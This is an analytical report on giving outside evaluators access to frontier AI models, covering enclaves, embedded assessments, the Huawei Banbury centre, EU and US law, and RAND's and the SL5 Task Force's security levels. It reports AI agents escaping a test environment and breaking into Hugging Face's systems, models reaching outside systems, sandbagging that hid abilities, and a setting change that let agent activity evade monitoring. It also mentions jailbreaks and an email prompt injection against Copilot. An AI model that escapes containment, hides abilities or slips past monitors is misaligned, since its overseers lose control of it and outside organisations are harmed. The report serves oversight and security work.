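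The plan's weak point is its sequence. Audits become mandatory only after successful pilots, but developers don't have to join the pilots and can expect a success to lead to the mandate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented. Someone has to give developers a reason to go first, such as a promise that companies in the pilot won't need a second audit to satisfy later rules. Two staff members of the EU AI Office, which supervises the largest models, were on the panel at the OpenMined event that featured Pour Demain's work. Their participation shows interest, but not a commitment to fund a pilot.

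### What happened at the Huawei centre

Britain has tried a facility in which a company paid, the state supervised and the company's secrets stayed on premises it ran. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury in 2010. The centre's engineers, who had British security clearance, examined the source code of equipment that British phone networks were buying. They were Huawei employees, which worried a parliamentary committee in 2013. The next year the government set up an oversight board, chaired by an official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Huawei, the phone companies and government departments also had seats on it.

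Engineers on Huawei's payroll were still critical of the company. The board's 2019 annual report describes serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and no material progress on the problems reported a year earlier. One centre is thin evidence, but it suggests that security clearance, a government chair and published reports can matter more than who pays the salaries.

The inspectors spent years reading Huawei's source code but couldn't confirm that it was the code running on phone networks. The networks run binaries, the machine instructions that a compiler makes from source code, and Huawei's build process didn't let the inspectors reliably reproduce those binaries.

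A facility for AI models could make the same mistake, as the Gemini pilot did when evaluators had to trust Google about which model they were testing. Comparing fingerprints of the model in the enclave and the model customers use would be enough if developers served exactly the file they put in the enclave. In practice, they often round the weights, convert them or split them across machines first, so an evaluator would need a record of each change that she could reproduce herself. She would also need someone she trusts to take the fingerprint on the machines that serve customers, because one supplied by the developer proves little.

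That link is worth settling before anybody negotiates over activations and gradients, because having access to the right model matters more than how deep the access is.

The British government could also restrict Huawei's sales in Britain. In July 2020 it ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, not the centre's findings, but the order showed what the government could do to a supplier it no longer trusted. A non-profit that finds something alarming in a model can publish it if its contract allows, but must rely on others to act.

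### Working on the developer's premises

The Banbury engineers worked on the company's premises but had the advantage of being in the inspecting country. An evaluator who goes to an AI company's offices gives up that advantage.

In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell thought that working on site was preferable but not yet feasible. No international body had authority comparable to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency over nuclear sites, and they expected fears about sovereignty and espionage to hinder the creation of one. They suggested voluntary on-site work in the meantime.

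Voluntary on-site work began in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). A METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents working inside the company. The evaluator found that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the activity would probably go unmonitored. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The system also missed the work of agents that other agents had started, a flaw Anthropic fixed within a day.

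The second visit followed an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved, but they couldn't query the model involved. They had planned to spend two days on site and stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and the AI agents that helped them used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

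In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to employee-like access, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has since endorsed the idea and set minimum conditions for it. OpenMined and Transluce, a research non-profit, have proposed methods. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI spent part of the autumn negotiating terms. Charnock and colleagues describe only the reviews in March and in the summer.

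None of this amounts to a promise of access to weights.

| Arrangement | What evaluators got, or would get | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Live tests of part of the agent-monitoring system | None described |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Transcripts, messages and talks with staff | None described, and no queries to the model |
| Anthropic's commitment | Permissions like those of its risk-assessment teams | Depends on what those teams may do |
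| OpenAI's commitment | Employee-like access | Depends on which employees |
| *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Access equal to that of comparable staff | White-box access to versions saved during training, for alignment tests |

The last row is a recommendation, and even it lists white-box access as only one of several options. If a company's senior alignment researchers can read activations and fine-tune models, an evaluator with the same permissions could too, without being able to take the weights. That would be de facto white-box access through a company laptop instead of an enclave. The agreement would have to name those tools, since employees' access varies by role and "employee-like" access might not include them.

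### Why developers want to host and evaluators hesitate

Developers have a sound security argument for hosting. Remote access means sending credentials over the internet to an organisation whose network may be weak. If those credentials allow deeper access, someone who stole them might be able to get at the weights, remove safeguards or plant a back door. On site, the developer can issue the laptops, escort the visitors and check what they take out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites established arrangements like this in other fields. In American patent cases, for example, experts may have to read an opponent's source code on the opponent's secured computers, with every inspection logged and no copies taken away.

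Visitors also learn things by accident, and a conversation in a corridor may be more useful to a competitor than a file of activations. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before they can join a competitor. Senior bank examiners in the United States already face a one-year ban on working for some of the banks they have examined. Evaluators under such a rule might pose less risk than the company's own engineers.

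Developers also have self-interested reasons to host the evaluator. The company can see what she looks at and prepare for it. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move awkward conversations to channels she can't see. The company also has access to any test questions and notes she keeps on its laptop. An embedded assessment therefore lacks much of the secrecy that AVERI obtained in the Gemini pilot.

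The company may also influence what the public learns. In the summer investigation, OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information apart from an agreed description of the scope and terms. Amodei has proposed a narrower right to redact. A company could remove security details, legally privileged material, and commercial or third-party secrets, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The commercial category is still wide, since a finding that a monitoring system doesn't work may well be commercially sensitive.

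An evaluator who has eaten lunch with the safety team for a year may also find it harder to write that their work is inadequate. Charnock et al. suggest rotating evaluators or having their off-site colleagues review the findings. Rotation is difficult in a field with so few qualified people, and each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

Enclaves and embedded evaluators would work better together than alone. An evaluator based at the company could put her own seal on the enclave's cabinet and check it every morning. She could also fingerprint the weights on the serving machines, the step that was missing in Banbury. The enclave would keep her questions off the company laptop if she encrypted them on her own machine.

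### What the law requires

European law goes furthest in requiring outside access to models, but it doesn't require access to the weights. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires adequately qualified independent evaluators to take part in testing the riskiest models. It calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, as Charnock and colleagues complained in January. A signatory could argue that an API with the safety filters off is appropriate, and no published rule clearly contradicts that.

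The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, either because a developer's documents haven't settled whether the developer complies or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. It can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

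The article doesn't mention weights. "Other suitable technical means" could reasonably cover reading activations inside an enclave, and a developer would have trouble calling that unsuitable if Pour Demain's pilots had already shown that it works. A demand for a copy of the weights would be much easier to fight in court, because the Commission would have to explain why a less dangerous method wasn't enough. The power belongs to the Commission, so a university researcher can't invoke it, though she could be one of the experts.

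ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides another route through its testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two of the most capable models for hacking. The testing gives a public body access to these models, but it isn't a precedent for white-box access, because an agency can measure how well a model breaks into computers by giving it tools and a target and watching what it does.

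Illinois takes a different approach with SB 315, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes a description of how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An independent auditor checks each year whether the company has complied with the law's section on these frameworks, and so may spend more time with documents and staff than with the model. If a company promised white-box tests by outsiders in its framework, the auditor could check whether they had happened, but those provisions don't require the company to promise them.

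RUSI wants developers, governments and evaluators to draw up a governance framework together, to cover threats including theft, manipulation of models and their use as weapons. Agreed rules would help most with deciding which researchers to admit, a decision the laws above leave largely to the company or the regulator.

### Evaluators from abroad

American export law could determine where the machine goes. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule therefore doesn't keep foreign evaluators out, but an American government might use a similar one to do so.

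Whether such an export control would apply depends on where the weights are. If a British evaluator sends prompts to a model in Virginia, the evaluator receives answers and the weights stay in Virginia. If the developer sends the weights to an enclave in Paris, they cross a border and are decrypted in France, even if nobody there can read them. American law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so an on-site visit could count as one. An enclave reduces that risk because the visitor never sees the weights. Before a foreign team began, the developer's lawyers would have to check the current rules for each model and any restriction specific to it.

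For the leading American models, this favours an enclave in the United States, in a data centre where the developer already keeps the weights. The developer can pay for the machine and guard it. An independent body should admit the researchers and keep the logs, and the evaluators should have their own seal on the cabinet. A government institute would be the natural choice to chair that body, as in Banbury, and evaluators from allied countries could work remotely. The European sites would still be useful for open models and those of European developers, and the EU could practise there before asking an American company for more access.

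## Whether outside access fits the highest level of weight security

A developer that puts an enclave in its own data centre still has to decide which attackers it is guarding against. Security measures that would stop a criminal gang can allow visiting researchers, but those meant to stop a foreign intelligence service's best team may not.

### Five levels, defined by the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), sets out the usual scale of five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

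| Level | Attackers a system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, penetration tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised users |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Limits on output built into hardware, confidential computing |
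| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it, so much of what would affect an evaluator at SL5 already applies at SL3. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could copy them. No "third-party service" may have access to the weights. An evaluator whose interface never hands over the weights would arguably comply with this rule, because RAND distinguishes access to weights from using them for inference.

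SL5 adds eight independent layers of security, formally verified hardware components, and protection equal to what the American government requires for its most sensitive secrets. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has since proposed a national programme to achieve it.

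RAND's suggested output limits can conflict. One would keep yearly output below 1% of the weights' size. Another would allow each of up to 50 researchers to take out 1 GB a month. If all 50 used their full allowance, 600 GB would leave the facility each year, about 81% of the size of a 744 GB model.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether output limits were extremely useful, or ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. An evaluator therefore has good reason to ask a developer which rules it considers essential. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the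 right next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

### The Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to make RAND's highest security level, SL5, practical for companies to build. Its participants include AI company decision-makers, chip providers and data-centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The project aims for leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

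Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues set out the Task Force's first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. An edition updated on 4 June has 43 controls in ten families. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

Under the draft, everything happens on a network with no outside connections. The network contains zones called "Weight Enclaves", which are not hardware enclaves. Any system that works directly on the weights, including systems for fine-tuning and interpretability, has to be in one. A Weight Enclave occupies a single building, runs only code that staff have tested and signed, and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

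Entry to the building is just as strict. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a cleared escort for the whole visit, and the company logs what these visitors do. No one may bring wireless devices inside.

The Task Force is also stricter about chips than RAND's later guidance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, which includes a note from August 2025, recommends commercial products from Intel, AMD and others. It also repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that safeguards digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which the attacks of October 2025 disproved. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can protect themselves even when the rest of the machine is hostile, and warn that such features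 take years to develop.

Developers' current RAND security levels are hard to establish. In *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker gives a personal estimate because the information is "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also says that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights, though this will probably become less common. A company that allows this does not meet even SL2. The Task Force's timetable implies that no leading developer had reached SL5 by March 2026.

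### Four kinds of outside work

Outside evaluators would run into different SL5 rules depending on what they wanted to do.

| Work | Rule it strains most | Possible concession | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Screening of all incoming data | Staff run the test on her behalf | Secrecy of the questions |
| Red-teaming | Blocking of malicious prompts | Cleared evaluators work on site | Remote access |
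| Activation research | No interactive coding near the weights | She explores a smaller or older model first | Discoveries only the new model could offer |
| Fine-tuning | Two-person control over the weights | Staff train a temporary version for her | Freedom to improvise |

A fixed benchmark needs very little output, but getting the questions in is difficult. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data, including prompts and evaluation data, in a separate staging area until software had checked it for attacks on the model. Staff would then read whatever the software flagged, or a sample of it. The software would flag many items in a benchmark containing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), so staff might read much of the benchmark, in which case the evaluation would no longer be double-blind.

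If staff are going to see the questions anyway, the evaluator may as well let them run the test. This suits a benchmark she is willing to retire afterwards. If she wants to reuse the benchmark, a cleared reviewer from another organisation could read the flagged questions instead. Either way, she needs evidence that staff tested the right model, such as a signed report from the hardware.

In red-teaming, the evaluator looks for prompts that make the model misbehave, and each attempt depends on the last answer. She needs only a text interface, which RAND lets even the public use at SL3. But RAND also wants the developer to block jailbreaks and questions about dangerous content, which are the prompts a red-teamer has to send. It also wants the developer to suspend accounts in severe cases and offer no separate interface that escapes the monitoring. The developer would have to exempt the evaluator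 from the blocking while still recording what she did.

At SL5 the examiner would also have to travel, because nobody can connect from outside. The Task Force would allow distant offices to join the network if they met the same building standards, so she might work in San Francisco on a model in another state. If she had no clearance, an employee would sit beside her and could read every prompt. With clearance, she could bring a cleared colleague of her own to satisfy the two-person rule for being in the room. But the draft's clearance is private, so the company would be vetting its own examiner. A government clearance would be better for both sides, especially as Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can stop a state.

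Activation research fits the draft worst, because a researcher who needs 40 attempts to find three important neurons would have to get her code tested and signed each time she changed it. One of RAND's SL3 options is an isolated room where engineers can run any code and see unlimited output, as long as no storage device enters or leaves. RAND's summary of SL5 seems compatible with such a room, but the Task Force's ban on interactive coding rules it out.

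The developer could instead sign a fixed set of research operations and let the researcher choose the prompts and layers, much as in Pour Demain's interface. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could combine individually harmless operations to extract data, and current chips have no defence against this. The physical output limit would at least keep such a theft small.

An outside researcher can avoid most of these problems by working out her method on an older model. Staff then have to sign only the finished program before it runs on the new model. But this doesn't help her find a mechanism that the older model lacks.

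Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it creates another version of the model for the company to guard, possibly one without safeguards. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that two people approve operations on protected models, one of them with the highest clearance. The training examples also have to pass the screening for data that could poison a model, and examples meant to remove a model's refusals would resemble such data.

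Yet some fine-tuning tests would be easy to run this way. In the UK institute's sandbagging contest, training on one correct answer restored the hidden abilities. Two employees could read that example in a minute, train a small adapter inside the Weight Enclave, run the test and delete the adapter. But the evaluator would have to wait for them whenever she wanted to try something else.

### Whether each visitor is another way in

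RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion, placing a spy among job applicants, and abusing approved access. Strong defences against one route don't compensate for weak defences against another. If a state had a 1% chance of recruiting any one person with access, its chance of recruiting at least one would be 18% with 20 such people and 26% with 30. RAND also quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says of persistent attackers that "the attack surface is the vulnerability." New tools and output channels add to the risk in the same way as new people, because each may contain a flaw that its designers missed.

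Outside evaluators may also be easier targets than staff. They often work for small organisations, and an evaluator who tests several companies' models could expose secrets from all of them. Even with the weights sealed, some of the ideas behind a model can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers for study, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Nobody could undo the leak, whereas a postponed evaluation can still take place later.

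The case for letting outsiders in anyway is strongest for the models that SL5 would protect. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company that is close to automating its own AI research and may earn more by using its best model for that work than by selling access to it. If the company kept the model to itself, customers would have no chance to notice that it was deceptive or dangerous. The public would have to rely on the company's word, at a time when the company could lose its lead by admitting a problem. Postponing outside evaluation could be as irreversible as a theft of the weights, because by then the model might already have helped build its successor.

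RAND's levels also rely on outsiders. SL2 requires an accredited outside organisation to test the security system, and SL3 requires an elite external team with access to its design and code. Someone who knows how the weights are protected could be at least as useful to a spy as someone who has studied the model's activations. If developers can vet people to test their security, they can probably vet a few to study activations. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, one of the RAND report's authors runs Irregular, which tests models for developers. He evidently thinks outside testing and strong security can coexist, though his company sells that testing.

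An enclave protects weights from employees as well as visitors. RAND says more restrictive interfaces can ease much of the conflict over how many people have access. For example, a company might have 200 employees who can read the weights directly. If it moves 180 of them to an interface that never shows the weights, and gives five outside evaluators the same interface, the number of people who can simply copy the file falls from 200 to 20. The five evaluators add some risk, but much less than the change removes.

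The case against outside access is therefore convincing if visitors get a copy of the weights, as Meta's researchers did, but much weaker if they use the same restricted interface as the staff. That interface might not withstand an attack by a state, though, because the chips the Task Force wants don't exist yet. Until they do, a developer that expects such an attack has good reason to require visitors to have clearance and work on site, but no comparable reason to refuse a benchmark that its own staff can run.

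### RUSI's attempt at a compromise

RUSI's taskforce paper from May 2026 deals with the same conflict. Its authors divide the risks of outside access into seven categories:

- theft of the model, including training an imitation on its answers
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the company built it
- manipulation of the model, for instance by planting a back door
- bypassing its safeguards
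- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- theft of an evaluator's login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

They treat the use of a model as a weapon as a possible result of these. They then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The ratings for the types that matter most to the four kinds of outside work include these:

| Access | Theft | Manipulation | Bypassed safeguards | Accidental exposure | Lingering access |
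|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

RUSI considers the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, not that an attack is likely. The ratings come from research, published incidents and expert judgement, and RUSI calls them indicative. They don't measure how much an enclave would reduce each risk, although RUSI lists enclaves among the technical controls for theft and accidental exposure. A researcher who can compute on activations but can't download the weights poses less of a theft risk than the table's "high" rating suggests.

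The other controls include screening evaluators, checking their organisations' security before granting access, and making logins expire automatically. RUSI's paper recommends that security not impede safety-critical evaluation, but this depends on the developer's goodwill because the paper proposes no remedy for evaluators a developer turns away.

Google supported the project, and RUSI says the views in the paper aren't necessarily Google's. The recommendation to keep evaluations going doesn't obviously favour a developer, though the lack of any remedy does. The paper covers only closed models and evaluations by companies or independent researchers, not government regulators. It also focuses on what people might do with their access and mostly sets aside models that misbehave on their own.

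### Models that reached outside systems

That last exclusion looked more serious in mid-2026, when it emerged that models under test had reached outside systems through badly configured evaluation environments, some of them run by a contractor. Anthropic temporarily suspended external cyber evaluations. RUSI's category of accidental exposure covers leaked information, but not a model that breaks into another organisation's computers. Thiergart and colleagues had also left measures specific to misaligned models for later versions of their draft.

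A better enclave for the weights would not have prevented this, because a model with tools can do harm while its weights stay inside the enclave. Suppose a model in an enclave is asked to find security flaws on a practice network. It writes a command as ordinary text, and a program outside the enclave runs the command on a connected machine and sends back the result. If somebody has left that machine connected to the internet, a command may reach a real company's systems.

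None of the enclave's protections would stop that command. Encryption and attestation don't restrict what the model writes, and a limit of 1 MB a day would let through thousands of 100-byte commands. Even a less capable tool can cause a leak. RUSI describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an outsider get private data by emailing hidden instructions, without touching the model's weights.

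An enclave can still keep a model from copying its own weights to another computer, and Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against spies to help prevent this. Preventing attacks on others depends on the machines that carry out the model's commands: what they connect to, who set them up, and who can stop them.

The incidents therefore weaken the case for letting evaluators or contractors run tool-based tests on their own machines. Even at SL3, RAND recommends that any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material have security to match the developer's. Few small evaluators could afford that. They could run the tests in the developer's facility, but then the developer would control the test environment as well as the model.

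The Task Force's isolated network, which has no outside connections, would contain a similar mistake better. Its draft puts experiments that models carry out themselves in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves but still on that network. A badly configured test could reach the developer's internal systems, but not another company over the internet. To run a realistic hacking test there, an outside evaluator would have to bring in imitation websites and company networks for the model to attack. The developer would have to screen all of this material for malicious code, including code the evaluator had put there on purpose.
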